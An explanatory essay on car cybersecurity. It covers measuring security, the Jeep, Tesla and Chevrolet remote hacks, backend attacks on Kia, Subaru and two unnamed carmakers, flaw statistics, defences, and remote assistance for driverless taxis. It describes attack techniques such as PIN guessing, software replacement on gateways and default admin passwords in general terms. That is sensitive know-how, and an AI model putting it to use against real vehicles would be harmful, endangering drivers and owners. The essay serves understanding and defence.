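In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) tried to apply the mathematics of reliability to security and ran into several problems. Even a weak system can run forever without a breach if nobody attacks it. Attackers abandon methods that fail and invent ones that neither they nor the owner had imagined, so the mix of inputs keeps changing. They can also practise out of the fleet owner's sight, for example on a car of the same model in a private garage. One breach may make the next ones easy, so breaches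 tend to cluster.

Password guessing shows how an attacker can make progress without any breach. Suppose a system has a four-digit code and no limit on attempts. The first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance. An attacker who has failed 9,000 times without repeating a guess has only 1,000 codes left, so the next guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The owner's record of 9,000 failed attacks and no breaches looks better every day, even though the next guess is ten times as likely to succeed as the first. The attacker could also sell the list of failed codes to someone else, who would start from there.

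Flaws can also stay hidden for years in designs that experts have studied, so a lack of known attacks doesn't show that a design is sound. Anderson and Needham discuss a method for exchanging secret keys in only three messages, which Denning and Sacco published in 1982. No attack on it was known until 1994, when another researcher noticed that anyone who received a message from a user could use it to impersonate that user to other people.

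Littlewood and colleagues don't treat the difference between attackers and nature as absolute, since unexpected natural events may surprise a system's owner as much as attacks do. They also suggest that if many people attack a system one after another, each with little effort, breaches might arrive steadily enough for a constant rate to be a fair approximation. So a company may learn something from its history of crude, frequent attacks, such as strangers trying stolen passwords on riders' accounts, but that history is a poor guide to the risk from a skilled group that spends a year preparing one attack.

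### One flaw in 3,000 cars

If each car in a fleet of 3,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of losing its steering through a worn part, the company should expect about 110 failures a year and would probably notice the problem within a week or two. If instead the parts are sound but all the cars share a software flaw, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses it against the whole fleet, the average number of failures is the same. However, a given year then has a 96% chance of passing without any failure, and when the failure comes, it affects all 3,000 cars on one day. A year without failures would therefore be strong evidence against the worn part but almost no evidence against the software flaw.

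Ordinary software faults can affect a whole fleet too. The fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses was in the software of about 3,000 vehicles. But a car had to encounter a school bus before the fault had any effect, so the incidents happened one at a time and people could notice a pattern. Depending on the design, an attacker might be able to exploit a flaw in many cars in the same minute, or only in one car at a time.

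Waymo estimates that its cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. A single attack on a fleet of 3,000 cars would cancel that gain if it caused serious crashes in 55 of them, which is fewer than one in 50. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such an attack is or how many crashes it would cause, so this comparison only illustrates the possible scale.

The same method works for future years. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, and with the same benefit per mile, they would avoid about 40 serious crashes a year. If an attack that causes N serious crashes has a yearly probability q, it cancels the benefit on average when:

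q × N = 40

For an attack that causes 55 crashes, q would have to be about 73% a year. For one that causes 300, it would have to be 13%, and for one that crashes all 3,000 cars, 1.3%, or once in 75 years. These figures are partly reassuring, because attacks would have to be very frequent or very large to outweigh the deaths and injuries prevented. But to be confident of the benefit, a company would need evidence that a fleet-wide attack is less likely than once in 75 years, and a few years of driving without incident cannot provide it.

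The sum is also a little unfair to driverless cars, because many of the human-driven cars they replace have network connections and computer-controlled brakes too. A full comparison would subtract the risk of attacks on those cars.

### Which safety evidence carries over

Some safety work also helps against attackers. The harm h appears in both formulas above, while the probability p appears only in the one for safety. Making a dangerous situation less harmful therefore helps in both cases, but making it rarer does nothing to stop someone who creates it on purpose.

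Physical limits are the clearest example. A shuttle whose motor cannot push it past 15 mph has about one nineteenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 65 mph, even if an attacker is controlling it. Crash tests at 15 mph are therefore good evidence about both accidents and attacks. This holds only if the limit is in the hardware, since an attacker may be able to change a speed limit set in software.

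Plausibility checks designed to catch faults also give some protection against hacking. A control unit might ignore a speed reading that jumps from 20 to 90 mph in a tenth of a second. That would catch a broken sensor or a clumsy attacker, but not an attacker who raises the false reading a little at a time. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar contest over lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Some attackers near the car can use a laser to make an object vanish from the lidar's data. Defenders look for the "shadow" that the object leaves behind, but an attacker may then cover the shadow with another false signal.

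Curran and colleagues also point out that researchers often count an attack as a success once they have fooled a sensor or a piece of software, without finding out whether the car would then do anything dangerous. A car that leaves wide gaps and cross-checks its sensors may come through some of these attacks unharmed. Few studies test the whole car in a range of situations, so it is hard to know how much protection this gives.

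Good code also helps with both safety and security. In *Security-Informed Safety*, a later article with the same title as the 2013 paper, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) name static analysis, in which engineers examine a program's text for mistakes without running it, as a method the two fields share. A mistake that lets a long input overwrite the wrong part of memory might crash the program by accident or let an attacker take it over. The safety and security teams may still disagree about what to fix first, because a bug that only a bizarre input can reach is a low priority for safety but possibly a high one for security.

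Mathematical proof carries over from normal use to deliberate attack better than any test does. *no safety without cyber security* recommends seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core that controls all other programs) with a proof that its code does what its specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, including those an attacker would choose, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes and the specification is right. A road test covers only the inputs that occurred during it. But nobody has a comparable proof for a whole self-driving car, which has to recognise pedestrians through its cameras, because no specification fully describes what a pedestrian looks like.

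Careful safety analysis can also show that a reported attack would not work. In 2013 Hugo Teso, a security researcher, took control of a plane in a flight simulator and claimed that an Android phone was enough to hijack a real plane. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a proper analysis would show that the simulation was unrealistic and that the attack would fail on certified flight systems.

### Measuring effort instead of miles

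Effort may be a better unit for security than time or distance. Reliability engineers ask how long a machine runs before it fails, and Littlewood and colleagues suggested asking how much effort an attacker needs to breach a system. Effort here includes money, hours, skill and experience. It also includes bribes, which take almost no time, so a measure based on time would miss them.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security function is:

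R(e) = P(E > e)

R(e) is the probability that the system withstands an attack of e hours of expert work. Suppose breaches occur at a constant average rate of one per 1,000 hours of this work. Then R(e) = exp(−e/1000), so the system has a 90% chance of surviving 100 hours of attack, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 hours, and a 5% chance of surviving 3,000.

The formula for clean miles then works for hours of unsuccessful attack. If five experts each spend six 40-hour weeks trying to break into a car and fail, the car has withstood 1,200 hours of attack. Dividing by 3.0 gives 95% confidence that the average effort needed to break in is more than 400 hours. That is a modest result, since one person could put in 400 hours in ten weeks, but it measures resistance to attack, which no number of clean miles can do.

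The weak point is the assumption of a constant rate. Attackers usually try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success falls as they go on, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. Littlewood and colleagues thought these effects might roughly cancel out, but had no data to show it. They also doubted another implication of a constant rate, that 100 people who each spend ten hours are as dangerous as one person who spends 1,000. Many successful attacks need a long chain of discoveries that nobody could make in ten hours.

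They admitted that they were far from a theory that could measure a real system's security, and suggested experiments with "tame" attackers. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues ran a pilot experiment, reported in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993). *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995), by the same four researchers, describes two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward. One obstacle is that hours alone don't measure effort. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* treats effort as a complex variable that includes the attacker's education, skill and experience, so 400 hours of a student's time is a different amount of effort from 400 hours of a specialist's.

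An effort figure also goes out of date, because better tools can cut a 1,000-hour attack to ten hours even if the car has not changed. To convert effort into a yearly risk, a company would have to know how much effort attackers will devote to its cars each year, which depends on what they stand to gain. The proposal does offer a more suitable unit and a rough way to compare two designs that the same team has attacked, but it does not produce a number that can be compared with a crash rate.

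### "If it's not secure, it's not safe"

Bloomfield and colleagues go further in a paper subtitled "If it's not secure, it's not safe". They argue that the claims in a safety case can't stand without security. The hazards stay the same, since unwanted braking is dangerous whatever causes it, but attackers change how likely each hazard is to lead to an accident. They can therefore undermine claims that an engineer had good reason to accept when considering only faults.

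To see how this works, take the claim that a driverless car does not brake without cause, supported by the calculation for two processors, by tests with overhead signs and by a count of unexplained hard stops. On the method of Bloomfield and colleagues, an engineer would go back over each piece of support:

- The calculation assumes that the processors fail independently, so the engineer has to check whether a single message or update could reach both.
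- The tests are evidence about the software that the company tested. The engineer needs a further argument that the cars on the road run that same software and that nobody changed it on the way.
- The count of hard stops is only as good as the log. Someone who can make a car brake may also be able to delete the entry.

The safety case also has to cover the future. Engineers can predict how a processor will wear out but not how attackers will improve, so the company may have to replace its equipment sooner. Bloomfield and colleagues outlined a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump and found that a significant portion of it had to deal with security explicitly.

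*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) applies the idea to self-driving cars and calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it ignores security. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) uses the slogan in its official advice, *Security-informed safety*. Putting the idea into practice has been slower. The SCSC, a British group of safety engineers, wrote *Security Informed Safety* (2025) because engineers still had little help with structuring an argument that covers both safety and security.

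The thesis is right as a rule for safety cases. Cars on real roads can be attacked, so a company that tells the public its cars are acceptably safe there cannot support that claim with evidence about faults alone. The processor calculation fails if one message can reach both processors, even when every failure rate in it is correct.

Taken literally, though, the slogan is too strong. Olovsson and colleagues point out that in most contexts nobody can guarantee that a system is completely secure. No connected car would then count as safe, and the word "safe" could not distinguish a car that hits pedestrians from one that doesn't. Security also has degrees, and some breaches, such as a leaked list of riders' journeys, need not put anyone in danger on the road. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves divide the issues in a system into those that concern only security, only safety, or both, which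 would make no sense if every insecure system were unsafe.

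## How have cars been hacked from a distance?

Hackers have reached cars from a distance in two ways. The first is to break in through the car's own mobile connection and then move across its internal wiring. Researchers have used this to interfere with brakes and steering, mostly at low speed. The second is to make the company's servers, known as the backend, send commands that the car accepts as genuine. Researchers have used this to locate cars and control their locks and engine start, but not their steering or brakes. The famous early attacks went through the car, but most recent ones have gone through the backend, which takes more knowledge of websites than of cars.

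### From a cable to a phone call

The research began with attacks over a wired connection. For *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues plugged a laptop into the diagnostic port that mechanics use on an ordinary production car. They sent their own messages on the CAN bus, and the control units acted on them. The researchers could stop the engine, lock the brakes on single wheels, or keep the brakes from working when the driver pressed the pedal. They could not steer the car because its steering was still mechanical.

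Many people in the field thought the experiment proved little, because someone who can plug a laptop into a car can also cut its brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues, from the same group of researchers, acknowledged this objection in their 2011 study and answered it by hacking into a car without touching it.

The 2011 car had fewer than 30 control units on several CAN buses, and its telematics unit was connected to every bus. The researchers called the telematics unit over the mobile network and got past a faulty check on who was calling. They then sent a message too long for the memory set aside for it. The excess overwrote part of the program, and the unit began to run the researchers' software. In one version of the attack, they dialled the car and played it a sound file from an iPod through earphones, with no computer needed during the call.

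They could also get in through Bluetooth. Any phone paired with the car could exploit a similar mistake, so a malicious app on the owner's phone would have been enough, wherever the app's author was. Without such an app, an attacker near the car could pair a laptop with it by guessing its PIN, and the driver would notice nothing. The car answered eight or nine guesses a minute and never stopped answering. With a four-digit PIN, an attacker needs about 5,000 guesses on average:

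5,000 ÷ 8.5 per minute ≈ 590 minutes, or about 10 hours

In three trials, the researchers took 13.5 hours, 12.5 hours and 15 minutes to guess correctly. If the car had accepted only ten guesses an hour, it would have taken them about three weeks on average.

Each of these entry points gave the researchers complete control of the car's computers. In 2010 they had assumed that manufacturers used several buses to isolate the important control units, but industry experts later told them the reasons were mostly bandwidth and ease of assembly. A few control units were connected to two buses and passed messages between them, so an attacker who reprogrammed one of these units could get from one bus to the other.

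The researchers did not name the car, but in 2015 *Wired* identified it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala. *Wired* also reported that General Motors had taken nearly five years to protect its cars fully, finishing with an over-the-air software update.

### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked a Jeep Cherokee from laptops about ten miles away while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired* who had agreed to be the test driver, was driving it at 70 mph near St. Louis. They turned on the fan, the radio and the wipers, then disabled the accelerator. The Jeep slowed to a crawl with a truck coming up behind. Nobody had modified the car beforehand.

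Miller and Valasek described the attack in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015). A barrier could have stopped them at any of four points:

1. **The mobile network.** The Jeep's entertainment system had its own connection through the carrier Sprint, whose network let one customer's device contact another's. The researchers could reach a Jeep on the other side of the country.
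2. **The entertainment system.** A service intended for programs inside the car also answered requests from the mobile network, and it did not ask for a password.
3. **The chip beside the CAN bus.** The entertainment system's main processor could not put messages on the bus. A separate chip did that, and its original software would not send whatever the researchers wanted. But the chip accepted new software without checking who had written it, so they replaced the software.
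4. **The control units.** These obeyed the messages that arrived, as they had in 2010.

How much the researchers could control depended on the Jeep's speed. At any speed, they could work the wipers, radio and locks, and they could disable the transmission, as they did on the highway. They could disable the brakes only at low speed, and turn the steering wheel only at low speed in reverse. *Cloudy View of Auto's Weak Spot* (gHale, 2026) describes the test as taking control of "steering, brakes and the accelerator", which is true but leaves out these limits.

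The limits came from ordinary safety engineering. To disable the brakes, the researchers used a command meant for mechanics, which the brake control unit rejects once the car is going faster than a walking or jogging pace. To turn the wheel, they imitated the parking assistant, which only needs to steer at low speeds. Nobody had designed these checks to stop an attacker, but they made the attack much less dangerous. The parking assistant also shows how a new feature can give an attacker more control. The 2009 Impala had no computer that could turn the wheels, so an attacker could not steer it remotely.

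A year later, Miller and Valasek got past some of the limits. The control units ignored commands that conflicted with the real sender's messages, so they first stopped the real sender from transmitting. They could then turn the wheel at speed. They did this with a laptop plugged into the Jeep, and Fiat Chrysler, its manufacturer, correctly pointed out that they had not shown they could do it remotely. But their remote attack of 2015 had also ended with them sending their own messages on the bus, so the speed limits alone were not a reliable defence.

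Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States and gave owners a software update that closed the flaw (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*). Miller and Valasek had estimated that at most 471,000 vehicles were open to their attack. Owners had to install the update from a USB stick or visit a dealer, which many people put off. But Sprint also blocked the attack on its own network, which restored the barrier at the first of the four points for every car at once.

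The Jeep had met the US safety standards of its day, which covered things like stopping distances and crash protection but included no test of resistance to hacking. Manufacturers certified their own cars against those standards. Fiat Chrysler's recall was the first by a US carmaker over a cybersecurity flaw, but the company said when announcing it, "No defect has been found". This was defensible in the narrow sense of safety, since no part had failed and the brakes carried out the commands they received.

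### The Tesla, and a faster repair

In September 2016, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, took over a Tesla Model S. Its researchers entered through the dashboard's web browser and reached the gateway that separates the entertainment system from the CAN bus. The gateway was a barrier that the 2011 sedan had lacked, but the researchers replaced its software with their own. They opened the boot and folded a mirror while the car was moving, and applied the brakes from 12 miles away.

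Tesla replied that the attack worked only if the driver used the browser while the car was connected to a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot nearby. So the attacker needed a transmitter near the car to get in, but could be far away afterwards. Tesla sent a fix over the air within ten days. It also began requiring a digital signature on new software for the car's control units, which addressed the weakness that had let the researchers past the gateway.

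### From the car to the company's servers

An owner can unlock a car from another city by phone because the backend relays the request to the car. An attacker who can impersonate the owner to the backend can send the same commands without knowing how a CAN bus works. Security researcher Sam Curry and various colleagues have spent several years looking for such flaws and have found ways to control cars from Honda, Nissan, Hyundai, Ford, Porsche and other brands.

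In June 2024, Curry and three colleagues found that Kia's backend did not properly check who was a dealer, so they could gain a dealer's powers. With only a car's number plate, they could look up its owner and add themselves as a second user, and the owner received no warning. They could then locate the car, unlock it, sound its horn and start its engine, but they could not drive it. The flaw affected Kias made after 2013, and Kia had repaired it by the time the researchers published their findings in September.

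In November 2024, Curry and Shubham Shah, another security researcher, gained access to a Subaru website for employees. They found that they could reset an employee's password without proving that they were that employee. The site had a second login check, but it ran only in the visitor's browser, where a visitor can remove it. The website let them unlock and start cars and showed where each car had been over the previous year. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and the two researchers published their account in January 2025.

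Shah and Curry's next find, described in *Hacking Two Automakers* (2026), affected two manufacturers. They took apart the phone apps of two car brands and found that both used ForgeRock, a commercial product that manages customers' accounts and logins. Each company's login servers had an administration console that could change how the servers worked. A filter in front of the servers blocked requests for the console, but the filter and the servers interpreted some web addresses differently, so a request could pass the filter and still reach the console.

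The console should then have been protected by a good password, but according to *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026), it still accepted the default one printed in the product's documentation. ForgeRock tells customers in its guidance to remove the console or protect it. Perhaps the companies thought the console did not need a strong password because nobody could reach it.

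Shah and Curry could use the login servers to create a valid session for any customer with an account on them. They could then locate the customer's car, lock and unlock its doors, and start and stop its engine. The owner might not have noticed, because the owner's app stayed logged in and the researchers could divert its notifications. They tested the complete attack only on US accounts and cars, with permission. Both companies fixed the flaw within about two hours of hearing about it and replaced the passwords and keys it had exposed.

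This is a common-cause failure across companies. Two competing manufacturers bought the same product and set it up in much the same way, so one discovery gave a way into both companies' systems.

Shah published a second account on the same day, *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (2026). It describes his investigation with Curry in July 2026 into the Australian systems of a company he calls only "the automaker". The researchers started with a number plate, which public registration websites in Australia link to a car's identification number. An internal tool on the open internet then linked that number to the owner's account. The company had also left an administrator's password in code that its website sent to every visitor. The researchers used this password, another way round a filter and a badly configured second login step to take over the account and unlock the car.

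The Australian company is probably one of the two manufacturers already described. Mascellino, who read both accounts, identifies it as one of them, and its logins ran on the same ForgeRock software. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the companies are anonymous, but it is safer to count two manufacturers and two separate attacks. If so, the two-hour repair did not fully secure both companies. The researchers found the flaw in the shared login servers in early 2026, and by July they could still get into one of the companies another way. Mascellino says Shah does not state when he reported the Australian flaws or whether the company has fixed them.

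Backends can also leak people's data without anyone sending a command to a car. gHale reports that data from about 800,000 electric cars made by Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Skoda had been open to anyone on the internet for months when the leak came to light in December 2024. The data included precise locations with owners' names and addresses or other contact details, so a stranger could have worked out where a particular person went and when. A group of ethical hackers found the leak after a tip from a whistleblower.

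None of these backend attacks reached the steering or the brakes, because the manufacturers chose not to include controls for them in their apps. If a company lets its servers send more powerful commands, anyone who breaks into those servers can send them too.

### Where the flaws are

Famous car hacks are a poor sample because researchers publish the striking ones. Wang, Ning and colleagues collected 649 flaws and confirmed each one on a real vehicle for *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026). Hacking contests on 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers produced 592 of them, or about 12 per vehicle, and independent researchers submitted the other 57.

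Cloud platforms, the servers that make up the backend, had 245 of the flaws, or 37.8%. Entertainment systems had 32.0%, phone apps about 10%, and telematics units about 4%. The share for cloud platforms was high partly because vehicles in the study connected to an average of 5.1 platforms each, often with different security standards.

The most common type of flaw was an authorisation error, in which a system lets someone do what they have no right to do. Wang and colleagues counted 236 of these among 649 flaws, or 36.4%. In 135 of them, the system gave access without a proper check, and in another 75 it had a weak password. These errors were about equally common in the two main locations, making up 39% of the flaws in cloud platforms and 36% of those in entertainment systems. The Kia and Subaru attacks therefore used a common type of flaw, though their effects were unusually large.

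Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden reached a similar result from different evidence, 413 flaws that others had reported to public databases, as Öz describes.

| | Wang and colleagues | Basu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 649 | 413 |
| Evidence | Attacks confirmed on real vehicles | Reports in public databases |
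| Period | January 2023 to April 2024 | January 2022 to September 2024 |
| Largest group | Cloud platforms, 37.8% | External applications, 36.2% |
| Second largest | Entertainment systems, 32.0% | Chips and embedded software, 23.5% |
| Telematics | About 4% | 14.8% |

The percentages in the top row are further apart than they look, because the two studies use different categories. Basu's "external applications" include phone apps and websites as well as cloud services. Adding apps and charging points to Wang's cloud platforms raises the share outside the vehicle to 49.5%. In both studies, software outside the car is the largest source of reported flaws, but the next-largest source differs. This may be because contestants sit in a car with a touchscreen in front of them, while public databases contain many reports about chips, which suppliers sell to several manufacturers.

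Basu and colleagues also compared their figures with research on 2010 to 2019. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services had nearly tripled, but warns that this describes the mix of reported flaws, not a driver's chance of being attacked. More people may have started looking for flaws in the websites. The definition of a car flaw also matters. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), an earlier study from the same two universities, counted 1,663 flaws between 2018 and September 2024.

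None of these counts measures danger on the road. Nordqvist reports that about 45% of the 413 flaws were rated high severity, but such a rating can reflect stolen data as easily as a threat to the brakes. The counts also give every flaw equal weight, although a flaw in an entertainment system may affect one model while one in a login server may affect every car the company has connected. The vehicles in the contests ranged from Level 1 to Level 3, so they included no driverless taxis.

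### What manufacturers changed

Manufacturers have added three main defences inside the car, and each one addresses a step in the attacks on the Jeep and the Tesla.

Starting with its 2018 models, Fiat Chrysler strengthened network separation with a "secure gateway" that blocks many diagnostic commands unless they come from a registered tool. The gateway would also have obstructed the 2010 laptop attack, but it burdens independent mechanics, who now have to register. A gateway helps only while it runs the manufacturer's software, and researchers were able to replace the software on Tesla's.

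Signed updates are the remedy for that. A control unit that requires a signature will install new software only if the manufacturer approved it. Here is a toy version. Every car stores two public numbers, 3 and 33, and the manufacturer keeps a third number, 7, to itself. The manufacturer boils a piece of software down to a short fingerprint, say 4, and computes:

4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33

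The signature is 16. The car checks it with the public numbers:

16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

This matches the fingerprint, so the car installs the software. If someone alters the software in transit, its fingerprint changes, perhaps to 5. The old signature still gives 4, so the car rejects the software. The right signature for 5 would be 14, but the attacker needs the secret 7 to compute it. Anyone could work out the 7 with numbers this small, but real keys of this type use numbers with more than 600 digits. Alice and Bob both had to keep their key secret, but the car holds no secret, so an attacker who takes one apart learns nothing that helps to forge a signature. If the chip beside the Jeep's CAN bus had made this check, Miller and Valasek could not have replaced its software so easily.

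Message authentication adds Alice and Bob's keyed code to messages on the CAN bus. Space is tight, because a message on the original bus carries at most 64 bits of data. A common scheme from AUTOSAR, an association of carmakers and their suppliers, uses 24 of those bits for the code and 8 for part of a counter, which leaves half the message for its content. The counter stops an attacker from replaying a recording of a genuine brake command, because the receiver would reject its old number.

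A 24-bit code has about 16.8 million possible values. An attacker who could send 1,000 guesses a second would need this long, on average, for one forged message to get through:

16,800,000 ÷ 1,000 = 16,800 seconds, or about 4.7 hours

A code of that length is enough if the control unit detects thousands of bad codes and reacts, but not if it keeps responding, as the 2011 car's Bluetooth did. Newer versions of the bus carry longer messages, so they have room for longer codes. Message authentication also fails against an attacker who takes over a control unit that holds the key. If the telematics unit is allowed to send unlock commands, an attacker who controls it can send commands that pass authentication.

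It is hard to tell how widely these defences have spread, or how well they work together. IOActive (2023), a security consultancy, found that critical flaws became less common between 2016 and 2018 and that manufacturers were building in more protection from the start, for example by limiting the privileges of programs that handle outside data. But it found that trends from 2018 to 2022 went against its predictions. Basu still advises manufacturers to keep driving systems strictly separate from entertainment systems, and gHale reports that weaknesses like the Jeep's still turn up.

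None of the three would have stopped the attacks on Kia, Subaru or the two unnamed companies. The commands came from the real backend in the normal way, so a car that checked every signature and every code would still have unlocked its doors. To prevent such attacks, the backend must check whether each command comes from someone allowed to send it to that car. Some simple measures help even when that check fails, such as telling the owner about a new user on the account through a channel the intruder can't switch off. However, Nordqvist points out that a secure login cannot replace controls inside the vehicle.

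### Has anyone done it to cause harm?

No malicious remote takeover of a moving car appears to be publicly known. Researchers carried out all the takeovers described above, on their own cars or with permission. Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that it knew of no injuries from hacking. Criminals do hack cars to steal them, for instance by pulling out a headlamp to reach the CAN bus behind it, but they have to be next to the car to do this.

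The closest known case involved a backend, the website a dealership used to control devices in its customers' cars. In early 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. The dealership had fitted the cars with a device that could disable them if the buyer fell behind on payments, though it could not stop a car that was already running. Police arrested a former employee who had allegedly logged in to the website with a colleague's password. The dealership ended the trouble by resetting its employees' passwords.

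The lack of worse cases is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do. Some attacks may also go unnoticed. Öz reports that only 17 flaws relevant to cars from Basu's study period appeared in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, but the catalogue can list only flaws whose use somebody detected. Neither of the accounts from November 2026 reports malicious use, but according to Mascellino, neither indicates whether the researchers looked for it.

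In Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026), Stephen Rivers argues that a hacker would have to defeat several layers of security to steer someone's car into a wall, and that the more realistic danger is many vehicles suddenly failing to start. He cites a Norwegian investigation that found the manufacturer of some Chinese-built electric buses had kept remote access to them through a mobile connection. The Norwegian authorities were more worried that someone could switch the buses off than that someone could drive them remotely.

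The cases so far support Rivers on which attack is easier. Miller and Valasek had to rewrite a chip's software to control one Jeep's brakes, and then only at low speed, while the man accused in Austin needed one password to disable more than 100 cars.

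## What changes when there is no driver to take over?

Without a driver, nobody in the car can notice strange behavior and respond to it. The company does some of the driver's work remotely, through staff and servers that an attacker may be able to reach. Driverless taxis also stop by themselves when something goes wrong, so an attacker might block streets without steering any of the cars. But a driverless fleet has one professional owner, who can repair every car much faster than private owners would.

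### What the driver did

A driver was never a complete defence against hacking. In the 2010 experiments the brakes did not respond when the driver pressed the pedal, and in 2015 Greenberg could not make the Jeep speed up with a truck behind him. But a driver can usually still steer for the shoulder, restart the car, or get out and warn the traffic. A rider in a driverless taxi can do little of this, and some of these taxis have no steering wheel or pedals. Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* that Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recently received federal approval for a paid service without manual controls. Nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, so there is often nobody in the car.

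Remote staff now do part of the driver's job. When a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

An ordinary connected car uses its link mostly for conveniences such as remote unlocking. A driverless fleet also relies on it for remote assistance, frequent software updates and shared maps, which make the cars safer in normal use. If one car finds a road closed, the company can mark the closure on the map for all the others, but a false closure would reach them in the same way. The cars also share the mistakes in their software. The recall over closed construction zones covered nearly 4,000 Waymos (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

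### How remote assistance works

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven companies with questions about remote assistance. For Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the work to that of a dispatcher who gives information to a human driver. Waymo went into more detail in its own reply. A typical exchange goes like this:

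1. The car meets something its software is unsure about, such as an odd obstruction, and sends a request. It stays in control of its own driving while it waits.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who is certified for that kind of question. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path. A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between the car and a US centre, and about 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. With the time the agent needs to think and respond, the exchange takes a matter of seconds.
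4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The agent then returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions by themselves before an answer arrives.

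*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says the public doesn't know how often cars need this help because all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Motional, one of the seven, did report that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 dealt with unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now that its cars are better at changing lanes to avoid them. But The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as Waymo expands to 15 US cities.

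### Advice and control

In remote driving, a distant person's commands go to the steering and brakes, so anyone who takes over that person's connection can drive the car. In remote assistance, an intruder can only make suggestions. If the intruder suggests a path into a wall, the car should detect the wall and reject the path. The intruder would also have to defeat the automated driving system to cause the crash.

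Remote driving also needs a fast link. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous, and a car at 30 mph travels 4 metres in that time. A delay is less dangerous when the remote operator only makes suggestions and the car does the driving, because the car checks each suggestion against current road conditions.

The car's ability to refuse advice protects it only when it has some evidence that the advice is wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped, as it should have, for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed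 School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the bus, and that the Waymo had been the first to stop.

A car can reject a path through a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. Here the software sent the question because its assessment of the bus was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. An attacker answering in the agent's place could have sent the car past the bus in the same way. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, agents can also approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, although the car still has to validate them. A false approval could therefore remove one of the car's usual restrictions.

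This still gives an attacker much less control than steering the car would. The attacker has to wait for the car to send a question, and Motional says its sessions typically take place when the car is stationary or moving very slowly.

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The case does cast doubt on whether cars would ignore dangerous answers to factual questions. It is weaker evidence about suggested paths, because the car can compare those with its own view of the road. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or saw outdated images. A foreign licence is an unlikely explanation, since the agent was in Michigan, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

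### The Senate hearing

On 4 February, the day after he sent his letters, Markey questioned Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026) hearing. Peña confirmed that some of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Markey said that this created "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). He had warned in his letter that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", as quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026).

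Peña replied that Waymo looks for vulnerabilities and reduces them, and said of its car, "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely."

This describes the agents' tools almost accurately. Waymo's agents have no remote steering wheel, so Markey's phrase "driver-like control" goes too far on this point.

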